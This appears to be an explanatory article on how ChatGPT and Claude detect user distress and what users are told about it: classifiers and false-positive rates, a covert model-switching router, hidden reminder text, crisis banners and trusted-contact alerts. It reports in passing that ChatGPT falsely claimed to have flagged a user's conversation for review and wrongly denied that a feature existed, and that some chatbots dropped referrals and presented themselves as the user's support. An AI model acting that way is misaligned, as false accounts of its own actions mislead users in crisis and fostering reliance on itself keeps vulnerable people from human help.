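# What users should be told when an AI system monitors them for distress

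## How AI systems detect distress and what they can tell the user

In distress monitoring, an automated system infers from what a user writes, says or does that they may be in emotional distress or at risk of harm. Companies that run chatbots and social platforms use it to decide when to soften an answer, show a helpline number, have an employee read a conversation or alert someone outside the company. The practice is recent among chatbot makers. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that in early 2025 investigators at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had published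 descriptions of systems that do. How much an operator should tell users about this monitoring, and when, depends a good deal on how the detection works and how often it is wrong.

### From message to intervention

In a hypothetical case, a woman named Dana asks a chatbot to help her write a letter ending the lease on her flat. When the chatbot asks for a moving date, she answers that the date hardly matters, since she won't be here by spring. She may be moving abroad or thinking about suicide, and nothing else in the conversation shows which.

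While the chatbot composes its reply, a separate program called a classifier processes the same text. It scores a message or conversation for a property, such as signs of suicidal intent, and flags it if the score is above a set threshold. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic describes its classifier as "a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations". Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the operator has set the threshold at 0.80, and Dana's message scores 0.83. The classifier flags the message, which triggers an intervention, meaning whatever the system or its operator does in response to a flag. If the operator had set the threshold at 0.85, the message would not have been flagged and Dana would have received only her letter.

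People choose the threshold, and small changes in it can greatly change how many users are flagged. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. To audit Ash, the researchers had a language model check 10,000 conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, four times each. Flagging a conversation if any of the four runs picked it out gave 576 flags, while requiring three of the four would have given 258. None of the 318 extra flags revealed a person at risk who had gone without crisis resources.

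The score can also depend on more than one sentence. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes on worrying things a user wrote earlier. The company keeps these notes for a limited time, and they can affect how ChatGPT responds in a later, separate conversation. If Dana had written something bleak two weeks ago, her remark about spring might get a more cautious answer tonight, and she would have no way to connect the two.

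Chatbot products usually have two distress detectors, a separate safety classifier and the chatbot itself, which companies also train to recognise distress. In the Ash audit of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 with suicidal or self-harm content that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. However, recognising distress doesn't always lead to a referral. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research in which chatbots spotted distress well but frequently failed to refer the user to any help.

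Because of this split, reliable notice has to come from the operator. A user who wants to know whether the system has flagged her will naturally ask the chatbot, which may have no record of what the other program did but can still answer confidently. Fortune (2025) described how Allan Brooks spiralled into paranoia over about three weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the full chats and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely claimed to have flagged the conversation for review.

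### What a flag can set off

The mildest intervention is a change of tone. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has since early 2023 trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language when someone writes about wanting to hurt themselves. A stronger intervention is to hand the conversation to a different model, as ChatGPT does with some sensitive exchanges. The next step up is a helpline banner. Claude's lists phone, text and chat services for the user's country, and the user can dismiss it.

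Human review, in which the operator's staff or contractors read a flagged conversation, is a bigger step because no person has seen the words until then. It is also slow, and capacity is limited. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* portrays a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. A third-party alert goes further by telling someone else, such as a relative or parent, about the user's apparent risk. The most serious form is a report to the police. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats against other people to law enforcement but was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

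Dana is least likely to notice the mildest interventions. A warmer tone looks like ordinary chatbot politeness, and she may not notice a change of model at all. She will notice a call from her sister or a police officer at the door, but by then it is too late for her to have any say. If an operator gives no notice, some users will therefore never find out that the system intervened, and others will get a very bad surprise.

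### What an operator can disclose, and when

"Telling users about monitoring" covers several different pieces of information. An operator can disclose that monitoring exists; what may follow from a flag; the criteria and thresholds that produce one; and the fact that the system has flagged this particular user. Each has its possible moments. Advance notice comes before any flag, for example at sign-up, in the settings or in a policy. Notice at the time comes in the conversation, when the system flags the user or changes its behaviour. Notice afterwards follows an intervention. Public reporting means published protocols or statistics, addressed to everyone and to no user in particular. Dana's case fills the grid like this:

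| | Advance notice | Notice at the time | Notice afterwards | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring exists** | A sentence at sign-up | A link in the banner explaining where it came from | A follow-up message about the scan | A published protocol |
| **What may follow** | A list of possible interventions, up to the police | "A reviewer may now read this chat" | An account of what the operator did | Yearly counts of reviews and alerts |
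| **Criteria and thresholds** | The kinds of talk that lead to a flag | The remark that led to this flag | The same, with a way to dispute it | Test results, error rates, the threshold itself |
| **The flag on this user** | Impossible, as no flag exists yet | "Our system picked up possible signs of risk" | "On Tuesday we alerted your sister" | Totals only |

Existing products explain their distress detection unevenly. Anthropic's published protocol for suicide and self-harm states that automated systems look for talk of either in its consumer app and that a banner follows. It lists some of the things that can bring up the banner, including fiction with significant themes of suicide and requests for advice on helping someone else, but gives no thresholds or error rates. Users who have just seen the banner can learn more if they read Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, which explains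 that the banner was "surfaced by a separate detection system, not from Claude directly", that using or ignoring the resources has no consequences for the account, and that Anthropic does not send conversations to the helplines.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* is the help page for an optional feature that can alert a person the user has chosen. It says that when the system flags a conversation for human review under this feature, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also says that if the user gets no such message, there has been no review under the feature and no alert, which is an assurance users rarely get.

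### How many people, and how many false flags

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that these percentages represented 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. The groups overlap, so these counts cannot be added together to get a total.

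ChatGPT has since grown to more than 900 million weekly users as of February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares reported in October 2025 held steady, the suicidal group alone would be about 1.35 million people. It is hard to know whether they did. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and user population changed, and Platformer hoped for updated data within six months or a year. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the October 2025 release in September 2026. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns who turn to chatbots for support, also used it that November.

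These shares are small, and smallness causes a problem familiar from medical screening. OpenAI made the comparison itself in a footnote: when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Two quantities describe how good a test is. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves alone. What a flagged user would want to know is neither of these. She would want to know how likely a flag is to be right, and that depends on how common the condition is:

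share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 15 of every 10,000 users are at risk, based on OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, rates invented for this example, would flag an average of 13.5 of those 15 users. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,985, or about 100 people who are not at risk (false positives).

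| Specificity | At risk and flagged | Not at risk but flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13.5 | 99.9 | about 113 | about 12% |
| 99.9% | 13.5 | 10.0 | about 23 | about 57% |

The second row describes a better classifier. An operator usually can't match it by raising the threshold on the first one, because a higher threshold also misses more people who are at risk. Reaching 99.9% is also harder than it looks, because errors add up across conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations, a user who has twenty of them in a week has about a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, assuming the errors are random. In practice, the errors will fall repeatedly on the same users, such as a crime novelist.

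Stamatis and colleagues also drew 600 Ash conversations at random and had clinicians read them without knowing how the grading model had scored them. The clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in 6. The model had flagged 11, including all 6, so about 55% of its flags were correct. Its specificity was 99.2%, close to the first row of the table, but its share of correct flags was close to the second. The difference comes from who uses the app. Ash is a product for mental health support, and 1% of the sampled conversations contained such content, nearly seven times the share in the invented population. If the same error rates applied where the share was 15 people in 10,000, only about 15% of flags would be correct. With only six cases, the model's true sensitivity is also uncertain and could be as low as 54%. A notice that would be fair on a therapy app could therefore be wrong most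 of the time on a general chatbot running the same software.

Dana's notice should describe the conversation rather than Dana, because that description is much more likely to be true. "You appear to be at risk of suicide" would be false for 88 of every 100 people who read it at 12% precision, and for 43 at 57%. Clinicians also seem to find the narrower judgement easier. In the Ash audit, two clinicians agreed on 97% of the conversations they both assessed, while OpenAI's experts agreed only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a chatbot's response to a user in difficulty was desirable. Anthropic says on its help page that its banner may appear when a conversation touches on topics that may relate to distress, and that it would rather offer help to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. Its classifier deliberately flags fiction, so a stronger claim about the reader would be false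 for some of the people who see the banner. OpenAI's sample alert to a trusted contact includes a similar caution that the system may not reflect what the user is feeling.

Hedged wording is enough for a banner, because a user flagged by mistake can dismiss it with one click. It is not enough for an alert or a police visit, so the usual remedy is to have a person check the flag first. Suppose, again for illustration, that reviewers confirm 90% of the true flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. Of the 113 people flagged, 17 remain, and about 71% of them are at risk. But reviewers have read the private conversations of about a hundred people who were never in danger, and have dismissed one or two who were. At 900 million users, the same rates would send some 10 million people's conversations to reviewers each week, which no company could manage. Operators that use human review therefore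 have to set a far stricter threshold for it, and so miss more people at risk. Users have reason to want to know whether an operator uses human review and how strict its threshold is.

### The main reasons on each side

Disclosure respects users' autonomy, because Dana can only decide what to confide if she knows who might read it and whom the operator might contact. It also avoids deception. A conversation with a chatbot feels private, and an operator that profits from that feeling while scanning the text lets users hold a false belief, even if it never states anything untrue. Disclosure also gives users a chance to correct errors. If Dana is moving to Lisbon, she could say so, and judging by the arithmetic, many flagged users probably have an error to correct. Finally, disclosure supports public accountability, because nobody can tell from one conversation whether a system is right 12%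 or 57% of the time, and only the operator has the totals.

The strongest reason against telling users about monitoring is that people at risk may say less, disguise what they mean or move to another service to avoid an intervention. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. If people like her stopped writing such things down, the danger would no longer be visible anywhere. In her case, though, it was visible only to software, and she died. Whether notice makes people hide their distress is an empirical question, and the evidence is discussed later.

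Alarm is a concern for fewer users, but for some it is serious. The examples OpenAI published in October 2025 include a frightened user who believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. It would be true to tell that person "An automated system has been analysing your messages", but it would be a terrible message to show them. Another concern is stigma. A label such as "at risk" can shame people whether or not it fits them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* cites earlier research that links suicidal thoughts with the sense of being a burden on others, and a message that someone now has to look into your case could plausibly feed that sense.

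The objections about concealment, alarm and stigma apply more to some disclosures than to others. The concern that users will conceal their distress applies most to publishing exact criteria and thresholds, which would show people what to avoid, and less to telling them that monitoring exists. Alarm and stigma are mainly concerns about what the system tells a flagged user during the conversation, so careful wording can address much of them. Publishing intervention counts and measured error rates for everyone raises almost none of these concerns.

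## Changes in how ChatGPT and Claude answer a distressed user

On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon answer some distressed users with a different model from the one they had picked. The week before, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself had sued the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. ChatGPT already had a router, a program that sends each request either to a quick chat model or to a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said the router would also send conversations with signs of "acute distress" to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected", because reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

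That post gave advance notice, but most users presumably didn't read it, and some found out about the router by accident. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a ChatGPT user's write-up (Lex, 2025), dates the discovery to 27 September, when people looking through the technical data behind their chats found replies from an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing a safety router. In his statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that ChatGPT might switch models mid-chat on "sensitive and emotional topics", one message at a time and only temporarily. He likened this to sending harder questions to reasoning models, and added that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked."

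The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that sensitive and emotional topics cover far more than acute distress, and heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be. Lex reviewed 48 exchanges and found that ChatGPT had switched models on messages that were affectionate or asked about the chatbot's persona but showed no sign of distress. When two messages made the same request, ChatGPT switched only for the one with warm, personal phrasing. Lex called the evidence irrefutable, which is too strong for one person's chats with a chatbot they had given a name. These chats can't show how often the router switched models on harmless messages across all users, but a few switches on cheerful messages are enough to show that it was not confined to acute distress.

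Many of the people who complained were paying customers. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quoted one who objected to "silent overrides" and a model picker that no longer had any effect, and confirmed that users could not turn the router off. Lex objected instead that if the official reason for a switch is acute distress, OpenAI is implicitly treating everyone it switches as a possible crisis case, including people who were only being friendly.

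Users were still angry when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its next model, GPT-5.1. The thread drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical, and The Decoder found that many concerned the router. Users said it had reacted to venting about work and to fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games, and they asked OpenAI to let paying customers turn it off. Some neurodivergent users, and others who used ChatGPT to manage daily life under stress, said the tool had become harder to rely on. OpenAI's staff answered few of the questions and eventually wrote that they had "a lot of feedback to work on". The Decoder also observed that the commenters were hardly typical, since most people who use ChatGPT never look at which model they have.

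### How ChatGPT shows a switch

Some users could see signs of the switch, so "silent" was not quite accurate. One user in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth* (2025), reported that the mobile app gave no sign of a switch, while the desktop version had a tiny information icon that showed the name GPT-5 on hover. In another thread, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, the original poster reported seeing a line stating that GPT-5 had answered, although the picker still showed GPT-4o. By the time of the Reddit session, some replies carried the label "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". These are users' reports, and the display evidently varied by device and over time.

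If Dana had seen one of these labels under the reply to her remark about spring, she would have learned that another model had answered, but not that the system had detected possible signs of risk. She would therefore have had no reason to explain that she was moving abroad. ChatGPT also switches models for reasons unrelated to distress, such as usage limits, and a user can't tell from the model name alone why it switched.

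Turley's promise that ChatGPT would name the model "when asked" has a similar gap, because Dana has to suspect something before she asks. The router also works message by message, so a harmless question like "Which model is this?" could go to her usual model, which would truthfully give its own name even if a different model wrote the reply she is asking about. And ChatGPT may be wrong about the system around it, as it was with Allan Brooks. Asking does sometimes work. In *Issue: Silent model downgrade*, a 2026 forum complaint about an unrelated switch, ChatGPT named a smaller model than the one the user had requested, and the technical data matched its answer.

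According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October 2025 the company updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to handle signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did. The router would now send messages showing such distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen the automatic setting or another model without reasoning, and ChatGPT would still name the active model on request. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that the updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standard. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which ended the switch that had caused most of the trouble.

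A label could then show less, because if the everyday model has itself learned to answer distress differently, its replies can change a great deal while its name stays the same. The release notes from October 2025 to August 2026 don't mention distress routing again, but they do present changes in tone as ordinary improvements. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant better at "adapting its tone contextually". In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index listed articles on crisis helplines and on choosing a model, but none with safety routing in its title. The names in the model picker have also become vaguer. On a help page for business customers, OpenAI explains that "Instant" refers to whatever fast model is current, so the model behind it can change.

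The safety summaries of May 2026, the notes that ChatGPT carries over from earlier chats, are even harder to notice. OpenAI reported that on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, they improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39% in its suicide and self-harm tests. In everyday chats, testers had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes don't make everyday replies worse, but also that users would struggle to tell from the replies that notes were used. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so presumably some contain mistakes. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't mention a way for users to see or correct the notes.

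### Claude's crisis banner and the long conversation reminder

Anthropic's main intervention is a visible crisis banner. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the helplines, according to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025). Anthropic has since added a link to the website of the nonprofit Koko, where users can anonymously make a short safety plan.

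Unlike a change of model, a banner gives the user visible notice at the time, but that notice is incomplete. After the banner appears, it doesn't appear again for about two hours, so during that time the user can't tell whether the classifier has flagged anything else. Nor does it show changes in Claude's own answers, which Anthropic shapes separately through training and through the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before a conversation starts. Those changes can be large. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1, the previous generation.

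During 2025 the company had also begun a much less visible practice of adding text to the end of users' messages in long chats, where Claude would read it as part of the input. People discovered this "long conversation reminder" because Claude's displayed reasoning quoted it. According to UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem*, the reminder contained instructions not to open with praise, to evaluate users' ideas critically, and to look out for signs of "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality". The article compared the effect to ordering someone who serves customers to stop being friendly and start watching them for signs of trouble.

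Anthropic had not told users in the chat that Claude's instructions would change. Users then found the instructions by accident, written for a machine and containing a list of psychiatric symptoms. The problem was worse because a conversation's length alone could trigger the reminder, so people who had spent an afternoon on a novel or a piece of software got it along with people who were losing touch with reality.

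In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, Mowshowitz (2025) called inserting text into chats a terrible strategy, partly because it destroys users' trust. To address Anthropic's fear that users would become unhealthily dependent on Claude, he recommended running a classifier alongside the chat and leaving the conversation alone. He assumed that little would go wrong if Anthropic dropped these measures, but conceded that insiders may know better. Even if he is wrong about that, a separate classifier is still preferable because it can pick out the few conversations that need attention without making Claude colder in all the others.

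Anthropic kept the reminder but acknowledged it in its published system prompts. The November 2025 version in *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5*, the Spanish edition of the page, says that Claude may forget its instructions in long conversations, so Anthropic may add reminders to the person's message. The January 2026 version still lists the reminder. Both versions also include nearly the same sentence about mania and psychosis, now as a standing instruction for every chat, and tell Claude to "share its concerns with the person openly". They add that reasonable disagreement with Claude doesn't count as detachment from reality, which helps protect users who simply argue a lot. Neither version tells Claude to let the user know when Anthropic has added a reminder.

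Published prompts are a limited form of disclosure. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. In September 2026 Willison complained that crucial portions were still unpublished. He had learned from Claude's answers that more blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on.

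OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for how models should behave. OpenAI treats it partly as a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it perfectly. In October 2025 the company extended the Spec's guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, so that models should acknowledge feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. In August 2026 it added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". These rules govern what a model says, but even an honest model can't tell Dana about a switch it hasn't been told about. Anthropic's instruction to share concerns openly comes closer to notifying the user, because if Claude says that it is worried and why, it also explains its change of tone.

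### When a user turns down help

The chatbots' advice can change as well as their tone. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots keep recommending outside help when users refuse it. The study used 2,550 scripted conversations, run in September 2026 with 17 chatbots, 150 with each. A simulated user began by disclosing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or an intent to act. Each time the chatbot recommended a person or service outside the chat, the user declined, up to ten times. Once the recommendations stopped or the user had declined ten times, the user changed the subject to medieval history. The main measure was persistence, the number of refusals after which the chatbot was still recommending outside help.

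All the conversations included a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. California has required that much of companion chatbots since January 2026. After the first refusal the chatbots went separate ways. Average persistence ran from 0.01 refusals for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and eight of the 17 stopped recommending outside help after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. Some of the results, in percent:

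| Chatbot | Conversations still recommending outside help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Conversations that recommended it again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 94.5 | 97.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7 | 78.1 | 99.2 | 54.7 |
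| ChatGPT default model | 0.0 | 43.1 | 98.4 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 90.7 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

In one conversation, a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers for two countries. When the user said they would rather keep talking to Claude, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about the user's safety but no longer mentioned anyone else who could help. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped recommending outside help sooner presented themselves as the user's support more often (rank correlation −0.80). Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what might keep the user from seeking it.

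The choice of chatbot made more difference than what the user had disclosed. After a user disclosed intent, chatbots kept suggesting outside help through an average of 1.26 more refusals than after a passive wish to be dead, although they were much more likely to raise it again once the subject had changed. Nepal and colleagues were able to compare older and newer versions of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half.

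Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. Gemini repeated the referral but almost never asked whether the user was safe, which is not obviously better. They also tested the models through a developer interface, without the consumer apps' system prompts and extra safety layers, and every refusal came from a fixed script, so the apps may well behave differently. The January 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 told Claude to avoid safety assessment questions in a suspected crisis, whereas the newer Claude models in the study, running without a prompt, asked about safety in at least nine replies out of ten. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested the Claude app with accounts set up as teenagers' and reported that it offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject. Still, the models differ far too much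 for the choice between them to be just a technical detail. A distressed user whom the router moves from one OpenAI model to another could get much more or much less encouragement to seek help, with nothing on the screen to explain the change.

### Whether a change of tone needs a notice

One argument for saying nothing is that a friend who hears something bleak in Dana's remark will slow down and speak more gently without announcing it. An announcement would spoil the effect and might well hurt. It would also be hard to decide when to make one, because a language model adapts its tone to every message, and reporting each adjustment would give the user too many trivial notices. Turley's comparison with harder questions also supports saying nothing, since nobody expects ChatGPT to ask permission before it thinks longer about an algebra problem.

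This is a convincing defence of a change in tone, but it doesn't justify the router's switch to another model. The friend who speaks more gently is still the same friend, and he can answer if Dana asks, "why are you talking to me like that?" After a switch, a different model replies because a program judged Dana to be distressed. Dana can't question that program, and the new model may have no information about its decision. The algebra comparison also fails, because a switch for distress depends on a guess about Dana's state of mind, and longer thought about algebra doesn't. At the error rates worked out earlier, that guess will often be wrong.

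Some users also rely on knowing which model is answering, because they are attached to it or because they have learned what it does well and plan around it. Another model can't easily replace one they are attached to. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* cites an OpenAI developer's explanation that GPT-4o's character came partly from chance in training and can't be reproduced. But most people never look at the model's name, and telling them that "5.1 thinking mini" has taken over gives them nothing they can use.

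The reason for the switch would be more useful than the name. A line such as "A different model answered this message because it seemed to touch on a sensitive topic" would give Dana a chance to mention Lisbon. OpenAI could show such a message, since ChatGPT already tells users in the chat about human review under its trusted contact feature. But if every switch came with a reason, people would gradually learn which remarks trigger the router. A general explanation in the settings would reveal less, but it wouldn't tell Dana why the switch happened tonight.

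Users therefore need notice when a separate program switches them to another model because of what it infers about their state of mind, or when a note about past distress shapes a later chat, but not when the same model words a sentence more gently. The shift that Nepal and colleagues recorded is harder to classify. Claude Opus 5 stopped mentioning outside help without a second program intervening, and a label would have been absurd. Claude could have addressed the shift in the reply itself, by telling the user that they could keep talking and that the crisis line was still there if they changed their mind.

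## Alerts to a trusted contact or a parent

A third-party alert reaches someone Dana knows, while a different model or a gentler tone affects only the chat. In ChatGPT, an adult user can choose a person for OpenAI to alert, and a parent can receive alerts about a teenager once they have linked their accounts. OpenAI tells the adult user much more about the alerts than it tells the teenager.

### How Trusted Contact works

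OpenAI launched the adult version, Trusted Contact, on 7 May 2026. It is optional and works only on personal accounts. A user aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) can nominate one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.

Suppose Dana nominates her sister. OpenAI advises Dana to talk to her sister beforehand but doesn't require it. Dana has to enter her sister's email address and can add a phone number. ChatGPT then sends the sister an invitation that gives Dana's name and email address and explains the role. The sister has a week to accept, and she doesn't need a ChatGPT account. If she declines or lets the week pass, OpenAI tells Dana, who can ask someone else.

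The next step comes only if the automated system detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT first tells Dana that the company may notify her sister. It also encourages her to contact her sister herself and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the conversation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the sister gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. OpenAI's sample message states that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". The message links to expert advice and contains nothing from the chat.

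Dana hears about the possible alert before her sister does, so she can ring her sister first and explain in her own words. But the notice, as OpenAI describes it, doesn't mention the reviewers. Unless Dana has read the help page, she may not realise that a stranger is about to read what she wrote.

Dana may also never hear how the review ended. OpenAI describes no follow-up message to the user, so she could spend the evening wondering whether her sister knows. Her sister might not tell her either. In *Being someone's trusted contact*, OpenAI says a contact can keep the conversation general at first, and none of its suggested openings mentions the alert. One of them is "You have not seemed like yourself lately", which the sister may have no reason to believe. OpenAI also suggests that a contact who can't reach the user consider trying another trusted person, so the news could reach people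 Dana didn't choose. A one-line message to Dana after the review, whatever the outcome, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

Dana can remove her sister as a contact at any time, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that stops an alert already under review, or describe a way for Dana to tell the reviewers that she only meant she was moving abroad. It is also slightly unclear what triggers an alert, because the launch announcement refers to self-harm and the help page to suicide. Someone who injures herself without wanting to die can't be sure whether the alerts cover her.

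### What the promise about human review covers

OpenAI says on its help page that if the user gets no notice about a possible alert, the conversation "will not be sent for human review". On its own, this sounds like a promise that nobody at OpenAI will read a private chat without first warning the user.

OpenAI's promise to warn users before a human review covers only reviews that could lead to a trusted contact alert. In its general explanation of how it handles data, OpenAI lists several reasons why authorised staff and contractors may look at what users write, including investigating abuse or a security incident, handling legal matters, and improving the models unless the user has opted out. It doesn't promise to tell the user in any of these cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mostly about violence, also explains that trained staff assess flagged accounts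 and conversations, but doesn't mention warning the user first.

Dana could easily misunderstand this. If she wrote something furious about her landlord, reviewers looking for threats of violence might read the chat, and without a notice she would wrongly believe that nobody had. Users with no trusted contact can't infer anything from the lack of a notice, since OpenAI has nobody to alert. OpenAI used the same wording in June 2026 and kept it when it revised the help page that summer. Changing "human review" to "trusted contact review" would make the sentence accurate.

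### Agreeing to an alert before a crisis

The best feature of Trusted Contact is that it lets Dana decide, while she is well, who should know. But it only helps people who have heard of it. In September 2026 NPR looked into how users find out. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, already used ChatGPT but had never received a message about the feature. Neither had Chatterjee's editor or several other users they asked. A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened her first ChatGPT account on her phone. The app didn't mention Trusted Contact when she signed up or began talking to the chatbot by voice.

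Lim then asked whether ChatGPT had such a feature. The chatbot replied that it couldn't see one and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It didn't confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee insisted. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't available in voice mode and that the company was working on it. That limitation may explain the mistake, but a user who believed the first answer would have stopped looking. By late August, OpenAI had added a line to its help page inviting people to ask ChatGPT about their trusted contact status, so the company evidently expected the chatbot to be able to answer.

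Raila reported "good adoption" but gave no figures. NPR's check covered a handful of people and one new account, far too few to show how many users know about the feature. OpenAI could answer that by publishing the share of adult users who have a trusted contact.

In typed chats, according to Raila, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a trusted contact when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. This is late, because Dana would still have to find the setting, choose someone and enter that person's details, and OpenAI could alert no one until the person accepted, which might take days. The timing also affects what her sister could infer from an invitation. She would learn nothing about how Dana feels if everyone named a contact at sign-up, as patients do at a doctor's surgery. But if ChatGPT suggests it only to people in distress, her sister could easily guess the reason for an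 invitation that arrives at midnight.

The clinicians NPR interviewed mostly favoured asking users early to choose a trusted contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, thought it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the nonprofit Now Matters Now, found the set-up simple when she tried it, but thought she might have struggled if she had been very upset. Her organisation runs peer support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived suicide attempts. In focus groups earlier in the year, some members had asked for a contact they could set up in advance "while they were thinking clearly".

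Jennifer Lockman, who runs the suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expected people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be reluctant to name a trusted contact when a chatbot suggested it, because they often feel like a burden. A trained clinician can work through that reluctance with patients and help them decide whom to name. Lockman doubted that a chatbot could do the same, though she still saw the feature as one more chance of human support.

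Lockman's objection limits what better publicity could achieve, because even people who know about the feature may not name a contact if they can't bear to tell anyone. But the objection applies mostly to suggestions made during a crisis. A routine question at sign-up doesn't require people to admit anything, so it should reach at least some of those she has in mind.

A user's consent can also become outdated. Dana might name her sister as her contact in May, but the two might no longer be speaking by November. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention reminders. A yearly message naming the current contact would give Dana a chance to change her mind and remind her that the monitoring exists.

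### What teenagers learn about alerts to parents

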